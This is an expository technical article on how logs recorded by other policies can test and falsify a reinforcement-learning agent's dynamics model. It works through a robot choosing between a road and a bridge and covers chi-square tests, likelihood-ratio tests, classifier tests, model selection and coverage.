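# Testing a learned dynamics model with data logged by other policies

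## Why a cautious agent's own data cannot correct some of its errors

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot's control program, learns from the results of its actions how to earn reward. Many agents plan with a dynamics model, which gives the probability of each next state of the world, given the current state and the agent's action. A wrong model can lead to a bad plan, so a cautious agent keeps a set of models that it considers possible and judges each plan by the worst result any of them predicts. This caution prevents accidents, but it also keeps the agent away from places where its models predict bad results. The agent gathers no data there, so it never finds out whether the models were wrong. Other people or machines may have been to those places and kept records, which might expose the errors.

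### Models, policies and logs

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) define it by finite lists of states and actions, a reward for each transition, a starting distribution and the transition probabilities. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value is the total reward it earns on average, usually with later rewards counting for less.

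The notation mostly follows Uehara and Sun (2021), *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*. P* is the true dynamics and P is a candidate model. A log is a list of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. Running a policy produces some state-action pairs often and others rarely or never, and these frequencies are the policy's occupancy. The letter d denotes the occupancy of the policy of interest, and ρ denotes the frequencies of state-action pairs in the log.

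Grand-Clément's simplest recipe for an uncertainty set starts from the transition frequencies in past data and admits every P whose probabilities lie within some margin of them, with the margin adjusted to the number of observations. The agent then solves

max over policies π of ( min over P in the uncertainty set of the value of π under P ).

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, derive the same formula from Bayesian statistics. Their agent, which they call pessimistic, ranks its models by posterior probability, keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold such as 95%, and maximises the worst case over those. Working systems approximate this idea. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) lists two common methods in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent has only a fixed log to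 learn from. One is a penalty wherever several learned models disagree, and the other is a zero-sum game between the policy and the model.

An uncertainty set can fail to contain P*. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) uses "ambiguity" for doubt about which member of a set is true, and "misspecification" for the possibility that the truth lies outside the set. Uehara and Sun's proof of a guarantee for pessimistic planning assumes that the set contains P*.

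### The road and the bridge

Suppose a robot makes the same trip repeatedly and can go by road or by bridge. The reward for taking the road is always 0.8. The reward for taking the bridge is 1 if the robot gets across and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected reward is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the crossing fails. The robot's uncertainty set contains values of p from 0.3 to 0.5, but the true value is 0.05.

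In the worst case the bridge is worth 0.5, less than the road's 0.8, so the robot takes the road. The bridge is actually worth 0.95, so the robot gives up 0.15 a trip, or 150 over a thousand trips. Its experience will never correct this, because all the candidate models make the same predictions about the road and therefore assign the same probability to any record of road trips, whatever their value of p. Even after ten thousand trips, Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. The robot sees no sign of an error, since the models predict 0.8 and it earns 0.8. The worst-case figure of 0.5 is also a correct lower bound on the bridge's value.

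In this example, the misspecified set is enough to keep the agent on the road. Its most favourable member, p = 0.3, makes the bridge worth only 0.7, so even an agent that planned for the best case would take the road. Misspecification makes the problem worse, but pessimism alone can cause it. Suppose the set ran from 0.03 to 0.5 and contained the true value. A best-case planner would try the bridge because it could be worth 0.97, while a worst-case planner would value it at 0.5 and stay on the road.

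Economists have studied the second case closely. In a game that Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, analyse, a player can take a safe payoff of a little over 1 or enter one of two guessing games against an opponent from a large population. The low-stakes game pays 1 or 2, the high-stakes game 0 or 4. A player with a single probability estimate for the opponent's move can bet on the likelier side and expect at least 2 from the high-stakes game, so this player never takes the safe payoff. A worst-case player who regards every pattern of play as possible sees a minimum of 1 in one game and 0 in the other, and takes it. By taking it the player observes nothing about how opponents behave, so every pattern stays possible and the choice stays justified. (The example leaves out the option of guessing by coin toss, which would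 guarantee 2.)

At such a resting point, called a self-confirming equilibrium, the player's beliefs fit all the evidence that the player's own behaviour produces. A willingness to experiment is not enough by itself to escape it. In a follow-up paper, *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019) derived self-confirming actions as the outcome of active experimentation by an ambiguity-averse decision maker.

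### What accuracy on the path guarantees

The robot's model predicts the road perfectly, and one might take that as a point in favour of what it predicts about the bridge. A standard result, the simulation lemma, makes clear how far such credit extends. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, state it as follows. Take a task of H steps with rewards between 0 and Rmax, and a model that differs from reality only in its transition probabilities. Suppose that on some set of state-action pairs the model's probabilities lie within ε of the true ones, in variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences). Suppose also that a policy π, run in the real world, stays within that set for the whole task with probability at least 1 − η. Then

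| value of π in reality − value of π in the model | ≤ H²·ε·Rmax + η·H·Rmax.

The first term covers small errors in the well-modelled region. Each of the H steps can go wrong with probability about ε, and each error can change the total reward by up to H·Rmax. The second term covers the chance that the policy leaves the region, after which the lemma gives no guarantee.

In the robot example, a trip counts as one step and Rmax = 1. The road policy never leaves the part that the model gets right, so ε and η are both zero and the predicted value is exact for every value of p. For the bridge policy, the model with p = 0.5 is off by 0.45 in variation distance. The bound is also 0.45, which equals the gap between 0.95 and 0.5. But calculating this bound requires knowing the true p. Someone with no data from the bridge has to leave it out of the trusted set. Then η = 1 and the bound is 1, which is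 uninformative because the value always lies between 0 and 1.

So the lemma certifies a model for a particular policy, and good predictions along the agent's own path don't show that the model is accurate elsewhere. Grand-Clément gives a small example of the same problem in robust planning. A policy has the same return under every model in the set, but the models disagree about the value of a state that the policy never reaches. The minimisation can select any of the allowed transition probabilities at such a state, because they don't affect the policy's return.

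Learned robot "world models", which predict future observations from a robot's actions, show a similar problem in practice. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), a model was fine-tuned on the official data for LIBERO, a set of robot manipulation tasks, and then tested on 484 held-out failure cases. Its predictions looked like successes in 80% of them. On a physical arm, the figure was 90% after fine-tuning on successful demonstrations alone. Adding failures that the researchers had verified by execution lowered these rates to an average of 38% on LIBERO and to 33% on the arm. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared seven world models and found that agreement with a policy's real success rate did not ensure that a model reproduced how the policy fails, or the conditions under which it starts to fail.

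### Errors that draw the agent in and errors that keep it away

Those world models are too optimistic, so a robot that planned with them would soon encounter the failures they didn't predict. The bridge robot's model is too pessimistic, so the robot avoids the actions that would reveal the error.

Now suppose the error runs the other way, so that the uncertainty set puts p between 0 and 0.1 but the true value is 0.5. The worst case for the bridge is now 0.9, so the robot crosses, and it fails about half the time. If p were 0.1, the highest value in the set, the probability of five or more failures in ten crossings would be roughly 1 in 600. Ten crossings will therefore usually be enough to discredit the whole set and give the robot a better model. Over those crossings, the robot earns on average 3 units less reward than it would have by taking the road.

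The contrapositive of the simulation lemma explains why this works. If the model's value for a policy is far from the real value, then the policy must, with some probability, visit state-action pairs that the model gets wrong. An agent that runs a policy because the model overrates it therefore collects data where the model is wrong, and Abbeel and Ng use this step to prove that their learning algorithm terminates. The contrapositive also applies to a policy that the model underrates. Crossing the bridge would take the robot to the state-action pairs its model gets wrong, but the robot has no reason to cross because the model underrates that policy.

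Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the hot stove effect. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that it arises even when a learner only samples bad-looking options less, without avoiding them entirely. In its example, the learner draws two payoffs from an option with a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, then draws ten more if the first two averaged above zero and one more otherwise. The final average is −0.141 in expectation, and about 59% of such learners end up with an average below zero. This happens because the later draws dilute a lucky start more than an unlucky one. Ten further draws shrink a first average of +1 to an expected 1/6, whereas one further draw shrinks a first average of −1 only to an expected −2/3. Bayesian learners' estimates are right on average across the whole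 population, but with normally distributed payoffs most of these learners still finish with estimates that are too low.

In Denrell's setting the bias fades as samples accumulate, but a worst-case planner that never goes back gets no more samples and so cannot correct its first error. The same pattern appears in automated self-improvement. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) analyses a loop that tries out changes to an AI system for understanding video and drops any change that scores below the current version on its first trial, rarely or never retesting it. If luck has inflated the current version's score by one standard deviation of the noise, the paper's formula implies that a loop that never retests will drop a slight but real improvement about 84% of the time. Its only estimate of a dropped change is the first one, which is biased downward.

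This limitation follows from what the agent was designed to do. Cohen and Hutter adapted an earlier optimistic agent by replacing a maximum over models with a minimum. They say that optimism is meant to encourage exploration and pessimism to discourage novelty. An agent that is good at avoiding novelty will be bad at discovering where it is too pessimistic.

### What an unseen error costs

One consequence is lost value, the 0.15 a trip. The size of this loss in real systems seems to depend on the data. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) found that in a simple bandit problem (a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs), conservative methods fail on low-quality datasets where a Bayesian agent does well. On larger benchmarks, their Bayesian method set new records on seven datasets but otherwise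 performed about as well as the leading conservative algorithms.

The robot's caution can also put it in danger. Suppose a landslide closes the road, and the only alternative to the bridge is a ford that the robot gets through 60% of the time. Its worst-case estimate for the bridge is still a 50% chance of success, so it takes the ford and fails 40% of the time, when it would have failed only 5% of the time on the bridge. If the ford is closed as well, the robot must cross the bridge using a model that no crossing has tested. The overall failure rate in that model is too high, but some details, such as how hard the robot can brake on the deck, may be wrong in a way that makes the bridge look safer than it is. Aviation has faced the same problem. Pilots avoid stalls, but a simulator that is wrong about stalls is a poor place to learn to recover from one. *Flight Simulation Training Device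 Qualification Standards* (2014), a proposed rule from the US Federal Aviation Administration, included new technical standards for full stalls and for recovery from upsets.

The most direct remedy is to send the robot over the bridge occasionally. This is sensible if a failure would ruin only one trip, but much less so if it would destroy the robot. The first crash in Abbeel and Ng's helicopter project happened during exploration, when a human pilot pushed the control sticks through their extreme ranges and the rotor head broke apart in mid-air. Cohen and Hutter make a related criticism of earlier work on robust planning, which assumes that transition probabilities are approximately known everywhere. To know them, the agent would first have to observe every failure state that the method is meant to avoid.

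### Records made by others

That leaves data from someone who has already been there, which can come from three main sources. The first is experts demonstrating the task, such as a driver who uses the bridge every morning. The second is earlier versions of the agent, which may have been less cautious or less competent. *WorldGuide* (2026) trains a world model partly on the failures of checkpoints, which are copies of a policy saved midway through its training. The third is other agents that behaved differently in the same surroundings. *Physical Canvas* (2026) ran randomised task policies on a real robot and kept the missed grasps and premature releases, because a model that has to evaluate imperfect policies must cover the states they get into.

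The bridge has ρ = 0 in the robot's own log but d = 1 under the policy of crossing it. In the driver's log, ρ might be well above zero there. How well a log from any source can test P depends on whether the logging policy visited the state-action pairs where P differs from P*, how often it visited them, and whether the outcomes it recorded there would have looked different if P had been right.

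## How a log is turned into a test of a model

The driver who crosses the bridge every morning leaves a record of the conditions at the start of each trip, the decision to cross and what happened next. A tester takes one such transition and feeds its state and action to the model P, which gives a probability for every possible next state. The tester then scores the recorded next state by where it falls in that prediction and adds up the scores over the log. To find out which totals would be normal if P were true, the tester either uses a formula or repeatedly draws artificial next states from P at the logged states and actions. The tester rejects P if the real total is among the most unusual totals, usually those with a combined probability of 5% or less under P. This threshold is the false-alarm rate, the chance of rejecting a correct model.

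### Counting outcomes

When the list of states is short, counting is enough. Su, Banerjee and Klabjan (2025), in *Central Limit Theorems for Transition Probabilities of Controlled Markov Chains*, give the test for logged data. For each state-action pair, compute

sum over next states of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count,

where the expected counts come from the model. If the model is right, this number approaches a chi-square distribution as the log grows, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of next states the model allows.

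Suppose the log holds 14 crossings, one of which failed, and the model's failure probability is p = 0.3. The expected counts under the model are 4.2 failures and 9.8 successes, so the statistic is 3.2²/4.2 + 3.2²/9.8 = 3.48. The 5% cut-off for one degree of freedom is 3.84, so the test narrowly fails to reject the model. However, part of the test's 5% false-rejection rate is used on logs with too many failures, and the chi-square formula is only approximate for so few crossings. An exact one-sided test for too few failures does better, as the calculation below shows.

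The tester does not need to know why the driver chose to cross. The probability of a whole log is the product of two parts: the logging policy's probabilities of choosing each action and the world's probabilities of producing each next state. The first part is the same for every dynamics model, so it cancels when the tester compares models. Su and colleagues prove that the limiting distribution of their statistic does not depend on the logging policy, which may change over time or react to the whole history. The policy must keep returning to every state-action pair, though, and the influence of the distant past must fade.

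This is convenient because the logging policy is often unknown. Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) note in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* that many applications cannot record action probabilities, for instance where machine learning and hand-written business rules make decisions together. However, the argument holds only if the recorded state is complete. If the driver checks the wind before setting out and the log omits the wind, the recorded crossings come from calm days, but the test compares them with a model of all days.

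### Why likelihood needs a competitor

For larger problems the usual score is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Its negative is a loss, so lower is better, but nobody knows how low it should be. A perfect model of a fair coin has an average loss of 0.69 per toss, because no model can predict the toss any better. On the bridge, where the true p is 0.05, the wrong model with p = 0.3 has an expected loss of only 0.40 per crossing. The true model would have 0.20, but a tester who sees only the 0.40 can't tell whether it comes from a bad model or a noisy bridge.

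Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, describes this ambiguity for models that first compress the state and then predict the compressed version. The problem is especially awkward for these models because each candidate compression has its own unavoidable noise. When all candidates predict the same states, they share the same unavoidable noise, so their losses can still be compared.

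Comparing a model's loss with the average loss it would have if it were correct doesn't solve the problem either. For the model with p = 0.3, that average is 0.61, so the real log makes this wrong model look better than it should. The check is useless for the model with p = 0.5, which gives every outcome a probability of one half, so its loss is 0.69 per crossing whether the driver always gets across or never does.

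What helps is a rival model. Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Universal Inference*, split the data in two, fit any competitor they like on one part, and compute on the other part

T = (probability of the data under the competitor) / (probability of the data under P).

The test rejects P if T exceeds 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate α of 5%. If P is true, T averages at most 1, because weighting each possible outcome by its probability under P cancels the denominator of T and leaves a sum of the competitor's probabilities. Since T is also non-negative, it exceeds 20 with probability at most 5%. The paper assumes independent samples, but the same cancellation works one transition at a time along a trajectory.

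The competitor can be a neural network with no statistical theory behind it. A bad competitor reduces the test's power but doesn't add false alarms. The competitor still needs to be flexible. If it were restricted to values of p between 0.3 and 0.5, it would share the robot's error, and T would stay near 1 or below.

This generality reduces the test's power. Suppose the tester has fitted a competitor with p = 0.05 on other crossings and then examines 14 new ones. With no failures, T against p = 0.3 is about 72, which is enough to reject. With one failure it is only about 9, which is not. The test therefore rejects only if there are no failures, which happens 49% of the time when p is really 0.05. Strieder and Drton (2022), in *On the choice of the splitting ratio*, call the threshold potentially "very conservative" and study how to divide the data to lose less power. Another remedy, which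 *Universal inference for variance components* (2025) restates, is to compare T with U/α, where U is a random number between 0 and 1. This keeps the false-alarm rate within α and raises the power in the bridge example to about 65%, but the verdict on a record with one failure then depends partly on the random draw of U. An exact calculation is better where one is possible, as it is for the bridge.

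### Residuals, classifiers and rollouts

If the next state is a measurement, such as the time a crossing takes, the model usually predicts a mean and a spread. The standardised residual is the recorded value minus the predicted mean, divided by the predicted standard deviation. For a correct model, these residuals have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If their variance is 4, the model's predicted standard deviations are about half as large as they should be. If their mean is −1, the model systematically overestimates. In a calibration check, about 30% of the transitions to which the model gave a 30% chance of failure should have failed. Unlike a raw likelihood, both checks have a known target value.

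Calibration checks can still miss errors that cancel. Suppose a bridge never fails in dry weather and fails on half of rainy days, and it rains one day in five. A model that predicts a 10% failure rate every day is perfectly calibrated over the year but wrong every day.

A classifier can look for discrepancies that nobody thought to list. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) labels the real samples 0 and the artificial ones 1, shuffles them, trains a classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two kinds of sample have the same distribution, accuracy should stay near 50%. For a dynamics model, the artificial samples should keep the logged states and actions and draw only the next state from P. Otherwise the classifier could succeed merely because the simulator visits different states from the logging policy. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive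 Two-Sample Inference* (2026) builds its comparison sample in this way, keeping each input and redrawing the outcome.

Sometimes the simulated data cover different states and actions from the logged data. *Completion-Aware Cross-Fidelity Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Line Bus Holding* (2026), a study of when buses should wait at stops, trains two classifiers to tell logged from simulated data. One takes the state, action, next state and elapsed time as input, and the other takes only the state and action. Subtracting the second classifier's log-odds from the first's removes the difference in which states and actions the data cover, leaving an estimate of log(P_log/P_sim), the mismatch in dynamics. According to the paper, this estimate reflects the dynamics of the system that produced the log, which may differ from those of the system on which the final policy runs.

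Even an ideal classifier may not get far above 50%, because its accuracy is one half plus half the variation distance between the two distributions. On the bridge, the models with p = 0.05 and p = 0.3 are 0.25 apart, so no classifier can exceed 62.5%. A weak classifier may do no better than chance even when the distributions differ. *The (Butter)fly Dream* (2026) compared 198 real video clips with 198 generated by each of several world models, using a logistic regression on the responses of a simulated fly's visual system. According to the paper, the result measures how well a linear classifier can separate those responses. If a linear classifier failed to separate them, a stronger one might still succeed.

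All these scores measure one-step predictions, whereas a planner uses predictions many steps ahead. A longer test starts the model at a logged state, replays the logged actions and compares the whole simulated future with the recorded one. In a noisy environment, this test can favour the wrong model. Jiang gives an example with two steps and two actions, left and right. The first step leads to state A or state C with equal probability, whatever the agent does. In A, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0, and in C the rewards are reversed. The wrong model predicts a state B in which both actions give a reward of ½.

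If the logger acts at random, the wrong model always predicts ½ and has a squared error of ¼. The true model simulates A or C at random, lands in the state opposite to the recorded one half the time, and has an average squared error of ½. The wrong model therefore scores better, however much data is logged. Yet under the wrong model no policy can earn more than ½, while in the real environment going left in A and right in C earns 1. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) analyses the same family of losses, named after the game-playing program MuZero, and shows that they can lead to wrong value estimates even when the model is the real environment.

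The bias also appears in a single step if the score is the distance between the recorded next state and one drawn from the model. If each crossing scores 1 when the simulated outcome differs from the real one and 0 otherwise, the true model, with failure probability p = 0.05, averages 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. A model in which the bridge never fails averages 0.05, a better score, since lower means closer. Distance scores therefore favor models that leave out noise, which may include the dangerous outcomes.

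Replaying logged actions also makes the test depend on the policy that chose them. A driver might turn back halfway across a bridge because the deck is icy. If the simulation replays that turn on a dry deck, it tests a combination of state and action that the driver would never have produced.

### Errors that an average hides

An average over the log weights each place by ρ, how often the logger went there. If 1% of the driver's trips use the bridge and the model is right about the road, the best classifier's accuracy on the whole log falls from 62.5% to 50.1%. The wrong model's excess loss falls from 0.20 per crossing to 0.002 per trip. But the error is still as large for a robot deciding whether to cross. Jiang notes that if the ratio d/ρ is bounded, the average error on the log can be used to bound the average error under another policy, but the guarantee is weak when the bound on the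 ratio is large.

Adding test statistics together has the same effect. If the model is right about 100 state-action pairs with two outcomes each, their chi-square statistics sum to about 100. A tester rejects the model at the 5% level only if the sum exceeds 124, and fourteen crossings without a failure add only 6. Su and colleagues show that the statistics for different pairs become independent as the log grows, so a tester can examine each one separately instead of summing them.

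To count transitions between continuous states, a test must first group the states. *Recurrent Neural Goodness-of-Fit Test for Time Series* (2024) divides the space into bins and compares how often real and generated sequences move between them. Its procedure for choosing the number of bins balances the risk that large bins average over local errors against the risk that small bins contain too few transitions for a useful comparison.

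### Rejecting a whole uncertainty set

The pessimistic robot plans over every p from 0.3 to 0.5, so rejecting the whole set requires data that are improbable under every value in it. For the bridge, only p = 0.3 needs checking, because few failures are more likely there than at any higher value in the set. A rule that rejects when failures are few and limits false alarms at p = 0.3 therefore limits them at the higher values too.

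Let the rule be to reject the set if at most one of 14 logged crossings failed. If p = 0.3, the probability of such a record is

0.7¹⁴ + 14 × 0.3 × 0.7¹³ = 0.0068 + 0.0407,

or about 4.7%, which is therefore the highest false-alarm rate for any model in the set. If p = 0.05, as it really is, the probability is

0.95¹⁴ + 14 × 0.05 × 0.95¹³ = 0.488 + 0.359,

or about 85%. This is the power of the test, the chance that it rejects a set that is in fact wrong. Fourteen is the smallest number of crossings for which a rule that tolerates one failure stays under 5%. Other rules trade data for power, and the last column gives the length of log they need on average if the logger crosses on 1% of trips.

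| Failures allowed | Crossings | False-alarm rate at p = 0.3 | Power at p = 0.05 | Trips logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 4.0% | 63% | 900 |
| 1 | 14 | 4.7% | 85% | 1,400 |
| 2 | 19 | 4.6% | 93% | 1,900 |

These figures are averages, so a log of 1,400 trips will have fewer than 14 crossings almost half the time. A tester needs roughly 2,100 trips to be 95% sure of getting at least 14. The tester should also fix the number of crossings in advance, because checking the result after each crossing and stopping as soon as it is significant would raise the false-alarm rate. Wasserman and colleagues offer a sequential version of their test that allows repeated checking.

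If the log has no crossings, no rule can use it to test p. Like the robot's own road trips, such a log is equally probable under every p, so a test based on it rejects the set equally often whether p is 0.05 or 0.3, and its power equals its false-alarm rate. A logger that crosses the bridge a few times and then stops is only a little better. Su and colleagues prove that if visits to a state-action pair stop in this way, there are worlds in which no estimator of the transition probabilities is guaranteed to converge to the true values as the log grows.

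Real uncertainty sets cover many places and often let the dynamics of each place vary independently, so that any allowed model of the bridge can be combined with any allowed model of the road. In that case, some model in the set fits the whole log if and only if each place has an allowed local model that fits the data logged there. The tester can therefore check the places one by one and reject the set as soon as one place has no allowed local model that fits its data.

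Testing each place separately fails when a common cause links the places. Suppose one of two bridges is exposed to the wind and the other is sheltered, and the robot doesn't know which is which. Its first model gives the north bridge a failure rate of 0.5 and the south bridge 0.1, and its second model swaps these rates. The log shows 14 crossings of each bridge, with one failure on each. The second model fits the north bridge and the first fits the south bridge, so neither bridge's data rules out both models. But each model fits the other bridge badly, because it predicts a failure rate of 0.5 there, and that rate would produce one failure or fewer in 14 crossings less than once in a thousand times. Only a joint test, which requires a single model to fit both bridges, rejects both models.

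For a joint test, the split likelihood ratio of Wasserman and colleagues works with little change. The tester finds the member of the set that best fits the test half of the log, and rejects the set if the competitor's likelihood on that half is at least 20 times this member's. If one unknown, such as the robot's weight, affects how the robot moves on both the road and the bridge, road trips also provide information about the bridge, provided that the assumed link is real.

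### Reusing a log and testing many places

If the robot fits a new model to the driver's log by setting p to the observed failure rate, and then tests the model on the same log, the expected counts equal the observed ones and the chi-square statistic is exactly zero, no matter how the bridge behaves. More complicated models don't fit as perfectly, but the test is still biased in their favour. The test data must therefore be separate from the fitting data. Holding out whole trajectories, as the bus study does, is better than splitting transitions at random, because neighbouring transitions from one trip are similar and a random split would put near-copies on both sides.

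Choosing what to test also uses the data. A tester who searches a log for the place where a model does worst, then tests it there on the same records, will find apparent errors even in a perfect model. Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, where they tested Pulse, a simulator of human physiology, against the records of 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis. They used 583 records to choose what to test and the other 11,094 to run the tests. They tested 1,442 hypotheses, each about one quantity, such as blood sodium, after a particular course of treatment in a particular group of patients.

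If each of 1,442 tests had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a perfect simulator could fail about 70 of them. Cornish and colleagues used Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value (the probability of data at least as extreme if the hypothesis is true) with 0.05/1,442, the next with 0.05/1,441 and so on. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The simulator they tested still failed for ten quantities. For instance, it consistently underestimated chloride and skin temperature and overestimated sodium and glucose. The procedure did not reject a hypothesis at any significance level when the records contained no patient with the relevant treatment and history.

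Such corrections reduce the test's power unless the tester collects more data. If the bridge is one of 100 places under test, a simple correction lowers its threshold from 5% to 0.05%. To keep the power at 85%, the tester needs 41 crossings, of which up to three may fail. At one crossing per hundred trips, collecting them takes about 4,100 trips instead of 1,400.

### What the agent may do with the verdict

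Suppose the log has 14 crossings with one failure, and the test rejects the set. That alone doesn't justify letting the robot use the bridge, because a cautious agent should now plan for the worst p that the data don't reject. With one failure in 14, the same exact test rejects every p above 0.297, so the bridge might be worth as little as 0.703. This is less than the road's 0.8, so the robot stays on the road. If none of the 14 crossings had failed, the limit would be 0.193 and the worst case 0.807, so the robot would cross.

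So the failure rate that matters for the decision is 0.2, where the bridge and the road are equally good. Rejecting every p of 0.2 or more while tolerating one failure takes 22 crossings, and if the true p is 0.05, the test succeeds about 70% of the time. Testing against the break-even rate also avoids the opposite problem, where a test with a big enough log rejects a model that predicts 0.051 when the true rate is 0.05, even though no decision depends on the difference.

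When a test rejects the model, the agent has reason to stop relying on it where it failed and to fit a new one there. *Epistemic Exploration for Generalizable Planning and Learning in Non-Stationary Settings* (2024) describes a planning agent that does this. The agent monitors the outcomes of each action with a chi-square test, and after a rejection it restarts its estimate of that action's effects. In the paper's running example, a robot's gripper becomes more slippery. Without the restart, years of old data would keep the estimate near its previous value. The new model then needs its own test, on data that was not used to fit it.

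Non-rejection supports much weaker conclusions than rejection. Even with 14 crossings the test misses the error 15% of the time, and with fewer it may be unable to detect it at all. If p were 0.3, five crossings would all succeed 17% of the time, so five successes are not enough to reject the set at the 5% level, but they hardly support it either. The robot may go on using its cautious plan, but it shouldn't count the result as confirmation unless the test had high power against errors large enough to matter. Cornish and colleagues similarly distinguish falsifying a simulator from certifying it. They show that records of other people's decisions can't certify a simulator without further assumptions, such as the absence of hidden variables, and that surviving many attempts at falsification doesn't make a simulator correct.

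### Choosing the best of several models

An engineer often has to choose among several simulators. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) study this choice in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, where the aim is to predict the value of a policy π from a log that another policy produced. Likelihood would be a natural criterion, but most complex simulators can generate next states without being able to compute their probabilities. Distance scores are biased towards simulators with too little noise. The paper's methods therefore compare predicted values instead of predicted states.

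Each candidate simulator i implies a function Q_i(s, a), the total reward it predicts if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. For the true dynamics, Q(s, a) equals, on average, the immediate reward r plus γ times the value of the next state s′, where γ discounts later rewards. The differences between the two sides in the log are noisy, and squaring them would bring back the problem of the unknown noise floor. Averaging them without squaring removes the noise, but it also lets an overestimate in one place cancel an underestimate in another. The paper's main method, LSTD-Tournament, scores candidate i by

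max over k of | average over the log of Q_k(s, a) × (Q_i(s, a) − r − γ·Q_i(s′, π)) |

and picks the candidate with the lowest score. Multiplying by each candidate's Q_k gives different places different weights, so that errors which cancel under one weighting may show up under another.

Two further methods make more use of the simulators by simulating one step with each candidate j and continuing with candidate i. This gives a list of guesses at the right-hand side of the equation. The regression-based method finds the guess that best fits the log and measures how far Q_i lies from it. The sign-flip method uses the guesses to decide where Q_i is too high or too low, and reverses the sign of the differences accordingly so that they can't cancel. The guarantees for both methods assume that one of the candidates is the true model, and they weaken as d/ρ grows.

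To compare the methods on cases with a known answer, the researchers made 15 versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with different gravity and another 15 with different amounts of random force. One version served as the real world and produced a log of 3,200 transitions. The researchers then used each method to choose among the candidate simulators, and scored it by how closely the chosen simulator predicted the real value of up to ten policies. Since every candidate was a working simulator, they could compute the Q-values by running it 128 times from each logged state, without training anything.

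LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable. Some other methods beat it in particular settings but failed badly when the true environment changed, and the distance score did poorly where noise was high, as theory predicts. In a smaller comparison with five candidates, the two simulator-based methods largely avoided such failures. LSTD-Tournament still generally did better than those two methods despite using less information, which surprised the researchers. The choice was hardest when the candidates differed by a moderate amount, because very different simulators are easy to tell apart, and very similar ones make such similar predictions that a wrong choice matters little.

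Another experiment kept the evaluated policy fixed and varied the log, mixing data from that policy with data from one that behaved very differently, having been trained with another network under stronger gravity. Most methods chose better simulators as the share of data from the evaluated policy rose. When the whole log came from policies that covered the evaluated policy's behaviour poorly, no method did consistently well, and in one environment LSTD-Tournament did worse than picking a simulator at random. The total number of transitions was therefore a poor guide to how useful a log was for choosing a simulator.

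A selection method always picks a model, even if all the candidates are bad. The researchers also left the true simulator out of the list, and the prediction errors of all the methods grew as the remaining candidates differed more from it. A method can also choose badly when the list contains a good model. In a small example from Liu, Thomas and Brunskill's *Model Selection for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, picking the model with the smallest estimated error gave much worse results than always using the correct one, and cross-validation only partly closed the gap.

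If an engineer gives the robot three models of the bridge, with failure probabilities p = 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and a log of 14 crossings with one failure, the model with p = 0.3 has the highest likelihood. The exact test still rejects that model on the same 14 crossings. Comparing likelihoods is enough to rank the three models, but showing that the best one is inadequate requires either a threshold calculated from that model or a competing model from outside the list.

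## Which errors a log can expose

If two worlds differ only in state-action pairs that the logging policy never visits, any given log is equally likely in both, so no test that uses only the log can tell them apart, however long the log is. For example, if every logged trip takes the road and none crosses the bridge, the log can't test the model's predictions about the bridge.

A few bridge crossings only slightly improve a test's ability to distinguish two models that differ only on the bridge. Suppose a log contains n independent trips, each of which uses the bridge with probability ρ, and the models are δ apart in variation distance on the bridge. The two distributions of possible logs are then at most nρδ apart, so a test's probability of rejecting a model is at most nρδ higher when the model is wrong than when it is right. For p = 0.05 and p = 0.3, δ is 0.25. If 1% of trips use the bridge,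 nρδ is also 0.25 after 100 trips, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has at most 30% power.

Ni and colleagues use a similar argument to show how badly worst-case planning can do. They construct two bandit problems so alike that no one can reliably tell from the log which one is real. No method can find a nearly optimal policy every time, because we could then work out the real problem from the policy it chose.

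### Coverage as a number

The usual measure of coverage is the concentrability coefficient

C∞ = the largest value of d(s, a)/ρ(s, a) over all state-action pairs,

where d is the occupancy of the policy of interest in the real world and ρ gives the frequencies in the log. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, count 0/0 as zero and a positive number divided by zero as infinity. A place therefore matters only if the policy visits it, and a single such place missing from the log makes the coefficient infinite. If 1% of the logged trips use the bridge, C∞ is 1/0.01 = 100 for the policy of always crossing and 1/0.99, or about 1.01, for the policy of always taking the road. The same log covers one policy well and the other badly.

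The coefficient is useful because it converts errors measured on the log into errors under another policy. Let g(s, a) be any measure of error that is never negative. Multiplying and dividing by ρ gives

average of g under d = sum of d·g = sum of (d/ρ)·ρ·g ≤ C∞ × (average of g under ρ).

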